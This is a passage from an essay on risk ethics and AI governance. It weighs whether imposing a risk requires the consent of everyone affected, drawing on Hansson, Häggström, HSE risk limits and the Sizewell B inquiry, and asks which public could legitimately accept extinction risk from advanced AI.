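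Some philosophers think lack of consent makes precaution obligatory. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar describe Petrenko and McArthur's argument that people may play Russian roulette with their own lives but not with someone else's, even if the chance of death is one in many millions. On this view, no *t* above zero is low enough without permission, even if other people would benefit.

But if the rule applied to every risk, it would forbid driving, since each driver imposes a small chance of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it. Sven Ove Hansson identified the general difficulty in 2006. Informed consent in medicine means that a patient can refuse, but if everyone affected by a large project could refuse, each person would have a veto. If only one person in a million objected to a new AI system, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Häggström adds that such a rule would have stopped much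 of the technological progress that made people richer. Yet if a majority can overrule the objectors, Hansson says, "informed consent" is the wrong name for the procedure, because individuals cannot opt out.

A ban also affects people who haven't consented to it, such as patients who hope that advanced AI will find a cure. If everyone affected had a veto, a government could neither permit the technology nor prohibit it. One can reply that a ban leaves these patients with an illness they already had, whereas a developer exposes people to a new danger. That is a reason to give more weight to the people the developer endangers, but not to give each of them a veto.

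Regulators already give consent some weight without making it a condition. HSE sets its upper limit at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, who have some choice about their jobs, and at a stricter 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. The limits grew out of an inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. According to HSE, the inspector, Frank Layfield, said public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk and asked for guidelines the public could debate. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* also recommends involving the public alongside the technical analysis.

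Häggström also prefers collective consent. He would want an election in which the danger from AI was a central issue and voters understood it, and he says no country has held one. Developers have a particularly weak claim to set the acceptable risk, since they would receive a large share of the profits and other people would bear nearly all the risk. An elected government has a better claim, but only on behalf of its own citizens. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, has about 4% of the world's population. If American voters accepted a 1% risk of extinction, they would be accepting it for the other 96% and for everyone not yet born. The *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't say which public would have to support development.
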